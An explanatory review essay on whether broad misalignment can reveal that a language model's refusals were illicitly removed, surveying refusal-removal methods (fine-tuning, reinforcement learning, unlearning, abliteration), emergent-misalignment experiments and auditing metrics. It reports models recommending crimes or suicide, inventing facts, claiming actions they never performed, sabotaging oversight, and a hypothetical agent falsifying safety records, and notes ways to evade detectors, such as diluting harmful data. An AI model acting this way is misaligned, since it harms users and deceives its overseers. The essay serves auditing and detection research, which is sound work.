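# Can broad misalignment reveal that an AI model's refusals were illicitly removed?

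## Refusal removal, its possible side effects, and who might look for them

Developers of large language models usually train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or instructions for making weapons. Anyone who has a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, can change them so that the model complies with such requests. This is called refusal removal. It is illicit when people do it without permission from whoever has authority over the model's safeguards, or hide it from that authority.

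Since early 2025 researchers have also known that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. They call this emergent misalignment. An auditor who finds a model giving malicious answers to ordinary questions might therefore infer that somebody removed its refusals. The inference works only if removing refusals causes such behaviour, but the experiments that made the effect famous mostly trained models on something else, such as insecure code or bad medical advice.

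A hypothetical chemical company uses AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) to do its compliance paperwork. A manager tells the agents to record pressure-valve inspections that nobody performed, and they refuse. The company's engineers secretly retrain the model, and the agents then fill in the records. A year later, a safety inspector investigating a leak receives a copy of the model.

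The agents' refusal mattered because falsifying records at scale used to require people, who may refuse, resign or call the regulator. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, argues for agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals order them to. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and break the law whenever that serves their principals' interests. Henchmen would be willing to fabricate or destroy evidence, and since they have no selfish interests, they would be less likely than a human accomplice to trade testimony for a plea bargain. The article focuses mainly on government, as does a related piece in Lawfare, which points out that soldiers ordered to assassinate a political rival would have a legal duty to refuse. The article leaves open how far the requirement should extend to private business.

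*Law-Following AI* suggests that, in high-stakes settings, deployers should have to demonstrate that an agent follows the law before they may use it. The chemical company would have passed, because its agents refused on the day it deployed them and were retrained only later.

### Four routes to a model that does not refuse

A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text, differ from prompt to prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Refusal behaviour is encoded in the weights, unlike the separate filters that a company may place around a model to screen prompts and replies, so removing it is permanent. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) uses this permanence to distinguish refusal removal from jailbreaking, in which a user words a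 prompt to get past the refusals of an unchanged model.

The most direct way to remove refusals is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with compliant replies, which it learns to imitate. A variant uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own replies and a scoring system rewards those that comply, so nobody has to supply harmful answers.

Unlearning trains directly against the refusals. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) collected a model's own refusals on one subject and trained it to make those replies less probable. This training doesn't specify what the model should do instead, so that depends on what it learned earlier.

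Abliteration usually involves no training. A model's activations differ between requests it refuses and requests it answers, and the direction of that difference is called the refusal direction. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce any activation in that direction.

Helpful-only training leaves refusals out from the start. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. The developers filtered safety-related queries and refusals out of the training data, then rewarded the model for answering every query. But a helpful-only version of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, still refused in some domains.

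Models that comply with harmful requests equally often can differ a good deal in other ways. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, applied fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and abliteration to the same two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three methods brought harmful compliance close to the top of a five-point scale. Fine-tuning did the most damage to the models' general ability and internal representations. The models trained with reinforcement learning still classified harmful requests as policy violations while fulfilling them.

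The same researchers then told the models to reflect on safety standards before answering. The harmfulness score fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for the Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 for the fine-tuned one. The Llama models did not show this gap, with scores falling from 5.0 to 2.7 after reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 after fine-tuning, so the results do not support the researchers' interpretation that the methods differ in general.

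Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, found a similar split in six models. Fine-tuning raised the rate of factually inconsistent summaries by 41 percentage points on average, while abliteration-style weight editing lowered it by about 2. General ability fell by 13.4% after fine-tuning and 2.2% after weight editing. Some of the damage from fine-tuning may have little to do with refusals, since most of the training data was unrelated book text. An auditor who looks for that damage could still easily pass an abliterated model.

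### How common it is

People remove refusals openly and in large numbers. By 9 September 2025, Sokhansanj had counted 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models from 1,303 accounts on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, which then hosted more than 2 million. Tracked downloads of the modified models came to 43.1 million, compared with 38.4 million for one mainstream model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites the repository count as a reason to build automated scanners.

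The count of 8,608 is based on labels, and the search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", so it probably includes some models whose refusals nobody altered. Sokhansanj tested a sample of 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a later and larger figure of 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 held original modified models, while 8,164 held compressed copies repackaged by other people. The number of original models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in November 2025.

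The chemical company could have downloaded one of these models and skipped the retraining. The public collection is also convenient for testing detection methods, but its makers advertise what they did, which a company with something to hide would not do.

### Three side effects that are easy to confuse

Broad misalignment means malicious, deceptive or unethical answers to questions unrelated to the training data. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. They don't count a wish for more power alone. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o was fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked for quick ways to make money. It suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, whereas the unmodified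 model had suggested freelance work and selling valuables.

Refusal spillover is the loss of refusals in categories the operator did not target. The chemical company wanted false inspection records, and spillover would mean that its model also writes phishing emails on request. When Mushtaq and colleagues used unlearning to reduce a Mistral model's refusals in a category they call safety, the model's refusal score there fell from 94 to about 37 out of 100. Its scores also fell from 67 to 10 on cybersecurity and from 96.5 to 39.5 on bias. They call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only whether the models refused, and a model that complies with every request may still never suggest a crime unprompted.

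Other changes in disposition are not obviously good or bad. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared ordinary and abliterated models on decisions that gave them no reason to refuse, and the ordinary models refused none of their 10,800. In both model families tested, abliteration changed how optimistic the decisions were and how long the models' justifications ran, and it reduced their use of words expressing uncertainty. Expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. This inconsistency makes it a poor signature, meaning a measurable side effect from which an auditor might infer what somebody did to a model. Kabir and Tiganj found something closer to dishonesty in their models from reinforcement learning, which claimed to have completed actions they could not perform and invented facts about things that do not exist.

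Broad misalignment and the loss of refusals can each occur without the other. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, report that models fine-tuned on insecure code typically still refuse explicitly harmful requests, even though they give malicious answers to other prompts. Models that they fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without showing the same broad misalignment. If that result holds up, the chemical company's model might falsify records and still give the inspector benign answers about everything else.

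### Why no test of the model can show that a removal was illicit

Even if the inspector establishes that the refusals are gone, whoever removed them may have had the right to do so. OpenAI had full authority over GPT-4o when it made the helpful-only version. Loosening refusals can also serve a commercial purpose because, as Mushtaq and colleagues argue, medical advice that could be harmful from a general assistant is essential in a medical chatbot. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, openly commissioned an uncensored one. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on uncensored models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, because they could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

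Security testers with written permission and the chemical company may have identical copies of a model, so every measurement of the two copies would give the same result. The two cases differ in their licences, contracts, permits and approval records, and whether an inspector can demand those depends on the inspector's legal powers.

Broad misalignment would not prove that a model's refusals had been illicitly removed, either. A company that fine-tuned a model in good faith on faulty repair manuals might make it broadly misaligned but leave its refusals intact.

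### What the auditor has to work with

| What the auditor has | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Sending prompts and reading replies | The operator can train the model to refuse well-known test prompts |
| Training data | Reading the examples behind the fine-tuning | Abliteration need not leave any, and the operator may hand over the wrong files |
| Internal activations | Recording the model's internal numbers on chosen texts | Some removals barely disturb them |
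| Full weights and a reference model | Subtracting one set of weights from the other | The auditor must know which model the operator started from |

An inspector with a full copy of the weights can produce answers and activations at will, but cannot read the training data from the weights. However, a cloud provider that runs fine-tuning jobs for customers may have that data.

The auditor compares the suspect model with an unmodified one, called the reference model. Without it, the suspect's answers are hard to interpret. Messenger found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which is labeled as an ordinary instruction-tuned model, complied with 95% of 20 harmful prompts. Mushtaq and colleagues measured a refusal score of 94 out of 100 for what appears to be the same model, before they modified it, on their own safety prompts. An inspector who used the first set of prompts without a reference model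 could accuse a company of removing refusals when it had changed nothing.

If the original model's publisher has released a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, a match proves that the suspect weights are the published ones. A mismatch proves much less because, as Messenger notes, the hash also changes when somebody takes routine steps like converting the file to another format or storing the weights at lower precision to save memory.

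Whatever access the inspector has, most tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a model counts as suspect. For example, a test might score models from 0 to 10, giving three tampered models 9, 7 and 4 and three untampered ones 6, 3 and 2. If the inspector flags every model above 5, they catch two of the three tampered models, a detection rate of 67%, and wrongly flag one of the three untampered models, a false-positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 removes the false positive and still catches two tampered models. Lowering it to 3.5 catches all three, but the false positive returns.

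AUROC describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random tampered model scores higher than a random innocent one:

AUROC = P(score of tampered model > score of innocent model), with ties counting as half.

The six models make nine pairs, and the tampered model scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

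AUROC doesn't reflect how rare tampering is, which matters a great deal to an inspector. Suppose 10 of 1,000 companies have tampered with their models, and a test detects 90% of tampering with a false-positive rate of 5%. It will flag 9 of the 10 companies that tampered and about 50 of the 990 that didn't.

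## Experiments on why narrow harmful training spreads

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that such answers made up 20% of responses to eight questions Betley's team had selected and 6% of responses to 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course.

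### Wrong answers in a single subject

That experiment did not show whether something about code was responsible. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight other subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones had more technical detail. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer in each subject, and on secure and insecure code.

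The researchers tested the resulting models on 44 questions from Betley and colleagues. Ten concern health, and seven invite unethical advice, like the request for a way to make money quickly that led the car-maintenance model to suggest robbing a bank. In others, the user asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, or says they are bored. GPT-4o graded the answers against a written rubric, more strictly than in the original work. The researchers resampled incoherent answers, and they read some of a model's high-scoring answers themselves before calling it misaligned.

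Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did, which rules out the subject matter or fine-tuning alone as the cause. Wrong advice had a similar effect in every subject tested. Insecure code had a weaker effect. The researchers attribute this to how they generated the data and to the code models' tendency to reply in code, which the grader did not count as misaligned. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Grading may explain part of that gap, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the rubric classed as incoherent.

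The wrong answers came from a model instructed to be wrong, so fine-tuning might have copied a bad attitude from the text. Such copying is less likely in reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before answering, on code, health, law and car maintenance. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones. Models rewarded for inaccuracy became more misaligned as training went on, but also less coherent, so the researchers reported results for the latest version of each model that was incoherent less than 5% of the time. Many of these versions were still significantly misaligned, and the effect was stronger in a helpful-only o3-mini than in the ordinary model. The researchers concluded that general misalignment is "easy to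 specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

One experiment kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share that were wrong. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice, but only at 75% for insecure code. An operator who diluted harmful examples with ordinary ones might therefore stay below the level at which these questions detect misalignment.

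Some bad training has effects that the 44 questions don't detect. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks. The models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but they scored zero for misalignment on the questions.

### The persona account

OpenAI's explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A villain in a novel, a forum troll and a conscientious doctor would each continue the same sentence differently, so a model has to learn how different characters talk to predict text well. Later training makes a helpful assistant the default character. Fine-tuning on wrong answers then changes the weights to make those answers more probable, which it can do by strengthening a careless or malicious character. Training on bad advice about cars can therefore also strengthen that character's other habits.

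A reader who tries to guess what sort of person wrote an anonymous text does something similar, and Bayes' rule puts numbers on it:

odds of a malicious character after the examples = odds before × (chance that a malicious character would produce them ÷ chance that a careful one would)

Suppose the odds that the model is playing a malicious character rather than a careful one start at 1 to 1,000, and that the malicious character gives bad answers 90% of the time and the careful one 1% of the time. Each bad answer multiplies the odds by 90, so the probability of the malicious character is about 8% after one bad answer, 89% after two and 99.9% after three. Training a neural network doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but the calculation suggests why the security course made such a difference. A careful assistant would also write vulnerable code for a teacher who asked for it, so those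 examples would barely change the odds.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction in activation space. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after fine-tuning and added them one at a time to the activations of the unmodified GPT-4o. The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a Nazi war criminal and a schemer from fan fiction. Adding it made the unmodified model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the o3-mini models.

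A single evil character doesn't fully explain the spread, though. Several of the other influential features relate to sarcasm, and different training sets activated different mixtures of features. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control or violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

Nadaf ran a more direct test on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from these differences in each of four unrelated domains. The sets had an overlap score of 0.513, while random directions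 would score about 0.0008.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations. The misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model with no bad training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is good evidence that the structure exists before the harmful training and that the spread depends on it. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect on the spread from the effect on learning. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the well-known contrast between insecure code and security-course data in the model's answers. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the security-course data.

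### Which texts feed the characters

If the characters come from pretraining, some texts should activate them especially strongly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the relevant features in four open models. They used a public collection because the models' own pretraining data is secret. They found dark fictional villains, stories of domination and coercion, and sarcastic opinion pieces on many topics. Many of the documents came from blogs and fan sites.

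Fine-tuning on these documents produced little misalignment, even after the researchers turned them into question-and-answer pairs. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote new pairs inspired by the same documents, fine-tuning on them produced a rate of up to 10.4%, with under 10% incoherence. Fine-tuning the same model on pairs inspired by random documents produced a rate of only 4.0%. The content therefore matters, but so does either the format or something about machine-written text, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

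Human writing can cause broad misalignment in other circumstances. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, and the most upvoted ones did too, though less. This makes it harder to infer intent from broad misalignment, since a company could train on the best answers it can find and still produce some.

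### Why the lesson does not stay narrow

A model trained only on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, showed that this narrow solution exists. They got models to learn it by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

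KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Such penalties usually discourage changes to a model's behaviour that the task doesn't require.

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow solution with the general one and found that the general solution had lower loss, meaning that the model assigned higher probability to the training examples. It also held up better when they perturbed it, and it had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. This may be because "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", and purely medical training data contains nothing that would penalise the simpler rule.

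Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrow solution without a penalty by varying the learning rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that learned the financial data equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. The experiment covers only one model and one data set, but its result agrees with Soligo and colleagues' findings. It is also the most encouraging result for detection, because it suggests that operators who train a model on harmful answers will get broad misalignment unless they take steps to avoid it.

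### What governs how far it spreads

Misalignment from narrow harmful training spreads unevenly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a prompt's subject from that of its task. They trained a model on harmful answers for each of the twelve combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation), then tested every model on all twelve. Misalignment was usually highest when the test task matched the training task, and changing the subject mattered less. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do.

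By that pattern, the chemical company's model would be more likely to falsify other kinds of records than to express sinister wishes for the world. Some prompts also leave more room for bad behaviour than others. An open-ended question about a risky investment allows a plausible but harmful answer, while a request to summarise a maths passage leaves little room for one.

Askin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, and the researchers arbitrarily labelled one "misaligned". Training the model to prefer that answer in one domain spread the preference to others, and it spread further on tasks the model had already learned well. Raising the share of "misaligned" answers in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread on the hardest task, from 7% to 15%, but hardly changed it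 on the easiest. Because the labels were arbitrary, the spread did not require the model to have a malicious character.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the persona account is wrong. They measured how far each of 822 chatbot prompts was from the training data in the original model's activations, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for evilness. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data set (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They chose the best layer for each model and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, both of which make a correlation look stronger. Still, the correlation measured the same way was only −0.07 before the harmful training.

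The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues changed the format of training sets but kept the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into functions in a computer program. This cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the basic effect but found it similarly sensitive to surface features. Whether they could misalign a model again after corrective training depended on whether the good and bad answers were about equally long.

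Li and colleagues challenged the persona account by comparing fine-tuned models with ordinary models prompted to act evil. Distance from the training data predicted the fine-tuned models' behaviour (an average correlation of −0.75 across four models) but not that of the prompted models (−0.08). However, the prompted models' individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one model, Olmo, the prompted and fine-tuned versions were practically the same. A persona that training strengthens mainly in situations similar to the training data would also produce a pattern like this, so the comparison is stronger evidence against a complete switch to an evil persona than against the persona account in general.

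Li and colleagues' other objection is harder to answer. Soligo and colleagues report that models trained on different harmful data sets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found high similarity between models trained on medical and financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical), but almost none between medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice, its misalignment rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. The models may still share some components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined attention heads, which move information between parts of a text, and reports that three of the five highest-ranked locations recurred in every fine-tuned model.

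### The dispute over breadth

Critics also doubt that the behaviour is as broad as the headline rates suggest. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ordinary data sets and found apparent misalignment with the standard test. Many of the answers marked as misaligned had instead carried over the content or format of the training data. A model trained on fiction told stories when users asked about serious dangers, and models trained to write database queries replied with queries. Hao and Andrews argue that misalignment should not count as emergent when the bad answers are about the training topic, or when that topic carries over into answers to open-ended questions. When they told the judge to look only for a general shift in character, the rates fell.

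*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) applies a similar rule. Its example is a model trained on risky financial advice, which will plausibly give a risky financial answer when asked how to make a quick buck. OpenAI's test is partly open to the same objection, since ten of its 44 questions concern health, as did one of the training sets. But the objection doesn't explain why a model trained on car maintenance would recommend counterfeiting.

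Jan Betley, first author of the original paper, replied in the comments on Hao and Andrews' post that the original judge had already set aside answers consisting of irrelevant code. He wrote that leakage matters less for establishing whether the effect exists, because researchers can look for clear cases by hand, but he agreed that it is crucial when claiming that one model is more misaligned than another. An auditor who compares a suspect model with a reference model makes that kind of claim.

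The most thorough answer so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen data sets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each model they dropped the items that matched the subject of its training. They then measured the change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

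susceptibility = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model whose share of bad answers rose from 20% to 60% would score 0.5. Twelve of the thirteen data sets had a counterpart with the same prompts but good answers, and models trained on the counterparts scored close to zero.

The effect survived this stricter test in most of the models. Ministral-3-14B had the highest average score, 0.565, but it lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, which may explain part of that score. Five others scored between 0.20 and 0.31. The two most recently released models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored lowest, at 0.079 and 0.001. Gemma-4-31B's score came mostly from deception. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it changed the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. They ran each combination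 once, so they can't say how much the scores would vary from run to run.

### What a detector would need from the theory

Broad misalignment could serve as a signature only if it appeared reliably after harmful training. Insecure code, the data set that started the field, seems not to produce it reliably. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, the eight models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the original eight questions, even though the larger test showed that they had become more discriminatory. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, insecure code causes broad misalignment only in versions specialised for coding.

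The misalignment would also have to result from removing refusals in particular. In most of the experiments on code and advice, a user asks an innocent question and the assistant harms them without saying so, whereas in training data for refusal removal, the user asks for something harmful and gets it. A malicious character would comply, but so would an obedient assistant that wishes no one harm, and the persona account alone isn't enough to predict which of the two the training would strengthen.

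The chemical company's manager openly asks for false inspection records, just as the user in the security course asked for vulnerable code, although the manager's purpose is much worse. Abliteration resembles the experiments even less, because it usually involves no training examples from which a model could learn a character.

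## Experiments on removing refusals alone

In a few experiments, researchers removed a model's refusals without also training it to give bad advice or write insecure code. Most then measured how often the model still refused, or how truthful and capable it remained. Only two teams also tested for broad misalignment, and neither found the general kind that training on bad advice produces.

### OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o

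Wang and colleagues asked the helpful-only GPT-4o their 44 questions before training it further, and their grader rated 7% of its answers as misaligned. The misaligned answers came from a few narrow areas, and the model showed no general misalignment.

In about half of the bad answers, the model responded to a harmless question about how to handle a personal problem by recommending suicide and giving detailed instructions. Most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

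The users had asked for nothing harmful, so obedience alone doesn't explain these answers. Wang and colleagues say the 7% appears to be misalignment generalising from the helpful-only training. But that training had covered requests for cruel insults and for instructions for self-harm and other dangerous or illegal activities, so the model was largely producing, without being asked, what it had been trained to produce on request. Hao and Andrews would not count bad answers on the training topic as emergent, so their rule would exclude most of the 7%.

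The score also depends on the mix of questions. A model that answered three of the 44 badly every time and the rest well would score about 7%. Four of the questions come from vulnerable users and six concern dangerous activities. An auditor who left those out might find nothing wrong with this model, and one who included more of them would report a much higher rate.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the helpful-only model on wrong advice, and it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did. This is the clearest evidence on whether broad misalignment can reveal removed refusals, because the model lacked refusals both before and after this training but became broadly misaligned only after it learned to give harmful answers.

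When the researchers trained the helpful-only model further on harmless human-written data, or on examples of cheating at coding tasks, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the original level while its answers stayed coherent. The bad answers still fell mostly into the same few areas. After training on human-written data, the ordinary GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only when it had also become incoherent. The rise in the helpful-only model's score could help an inspector, because a company that removes refusals may well fine-tune the model for its own work too. However, training on correct machine-written answers lowered the score or left it about the same, and the researchers don't know whether other models behave this way.

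The other team, Betley and colleagues, used models fine-tuned to stop refusing, but only as a comparison group for their insecure-code models. They found that this group lacked "the same broad misalignment", which doesn't rule out a weaker effect. The two groups also differed markedly on a test of ethical choices in social situations and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

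### Unlearning refusals one category at a time

The chemical company wants false inspection records and does not need a model that helps with hacking. Mushtaq and colleagues tested whether unlearning can remove one kind of refusal and leave the others in place. For training data, they collected a Mistral model's refusals to 620 cybersecurity prompts, a Qwen model's refusals to 700, and both models' replies to 637 prompts in a broader category they call safety.

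Let r be the probability that the new model gives a certain refusal, divided by the probability that the original model gives it. The quantity that training minimises then simplifies to:

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β), averaged over all the collected refusals

The setting β controls how the loss responds to changes in r. With β = 1, the loss is 1.39 at the start (r = 1) and 0.19 once the refusal has become ten times less probable. Training changes the model less as refusals become rare, which limits the damage to the rest of the model. The researchers also rejected any version whose score on a general-knowledge test had dropped by 3% or more. But the formula does not protect refusals in other categories.

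The table gives refusal scores out of 100 for both models, before and after unlearning.

| Category tested | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity unlearned | Qwen, safety unlearned | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity unlearned | Mistral, safety unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 93 | 10 | 13 | 67 | 6 | 10 |
| Safety | 98 | 91 | 18.3 | 94 | 64 | 36.6 |
| Bias | 100 | 94.5 | 62 | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 |
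| Toxicity | 100 | 100 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 96.5 |
| Sensitive content | 35 | 24.6 | 7 | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 |
| Medical and legal | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 |
| Privacy | 32 | 32 | 25 | 28 | 28 | 9.5 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals in Qwen came close to removing those refusals alone. Its cybersecurity score fell from 93 to 10, while its safety score fell only from 98 to 91. The same procedure lowered Mistral's safety score by 30 points. Unlearning safety refusals had much wider effects in both models, and reduced cybersecurity refusals almost as much as targeting them directly.

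Part of the contrast in Qwen may come from the training method. To remove cybersecurity refusals, the researchers trained only a small set of add-on weights. When they tried this for safety refusals, Qwen began writing its refusals as computer code, so they retrained the whole model instead. In Mistral, they trained only add-on weights for both categories, and removing safety refusals still had wider effects, so the category itself probably matters.

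The researchers also tried to predict the spillover. Before unlearning, they used 200 prompts per category to find one direction in Mistral's activations for cybersecurity and another for safety. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for safety prompts, and the safety direction overlapped with every other category. Unlearning later weakened refusals in much the same pattern. The correlation is loose, with only two directions and seven categories, but it suggests that an auditor could use the original model to estimate which refusals will weaken together.

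These scores measure refusals, not malice, although the researchers call the result emergent misalignment. The bias test uses questions about religion, and a model that stops refusing them would get the same lower score whether it answered fairly or with prejudice. Qwen's refusals of harmless prompts also fell from 51.5 to 10.5 after safety unlearning, a change many users would welcome.

An operator can contain much of the spillover. The researchers repeated the safety unlearning but added refusals from the other categories and ordinary harmless examples to the training data. Mistral's cybersecurity score recovered completely, to 69.5, but its bias score reached only 56.5. Qwen recovered to 55 on cybersecurity and 70 on bias. Safety refusals stayed low, at about 41 in Mistral and 16 in Qwen.

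The same extra data worked better when the researchers fine-tuned Mistral on compliant answers. Safety refusals fell to 27.7, while bias stayed at 96, close to the original. Cybersecurity refusals rose from 67 to 99, and an inspector with a reference model might find that increase suspicious. The approach did more damage to Qwen, lowering its general-knowledge score from 71.7 to 63.

### Three methods on the same two models

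Reinforcement learning on one category of harmful prompts spread harmful behavior to other categories far more than unlearning did. Kabir and Tiganj used it to train versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on eight harmful prompts from a single category, such as deception or criminal activities, and tested each version on 16 categories. Harmfulness averaged about 4.6 out of 5 and was only slightly lower outside the training category than within it. The version trained on privacy prompts was the main exception.

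For their main comparison, they fine-tuned one copy of each model and trained a second with reinforcement learning, both on 64 harmful prompts from mixed categories, and abliterated a third. They gave every copy many standard tests, and the results of four appear below as percentages.

| Test | Model | Original | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 62.9 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 45.9 |
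| TruthfulQA | Llama | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.8 | 41.4 |
| Ethical judgement (virtue) | Qwen | 92.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 80.1 |
| Ethical judgement (virtue) | Llama | 87.0 | 70.2 | 87.4 | 35.2 |
| School maths | Qwen | 83.8 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 74.6 |
| School maths | Llama | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 2.4 |
| Inventing facts about things that don't exist (lower is better) | Qwen | 60.8 | 98.8 | 75.5 | 96.8 |
| Inventing facts about things that don't exist (lower is better) | Llama | 16.0 | 97.0 | 12.5 | 98.3 |

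The fine-tuned Llama's score for ethical judgement fell from 87.0 to 35.2, but it could also hardly do school maths any more, and it failed every programming problem. A model in that state would do badly on any test, so the ethics score is weak evidence about its character. The fine-tuned Qwen is more informative because it kept most of its mathematical ability but lost 17 points on TruthfulQA and 12 on ethical judgement.

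The Llama model trained with reinforcement learning gives the best evidence in this comparison that refusal removal can do more than stop refusals. It kept its maths ability but lost 10 points on TruthfulQA and almost 17 on ethical judgement. Qwen, trained in the same way, lost 3 points on TruthfulQA and none on ethical judgement, so an auditor couldn't count on seeing this effect. These tests also measure how well a model judges ethical situations, and a model can get worse at that without suggesting crimes to people who ask for help with something else.

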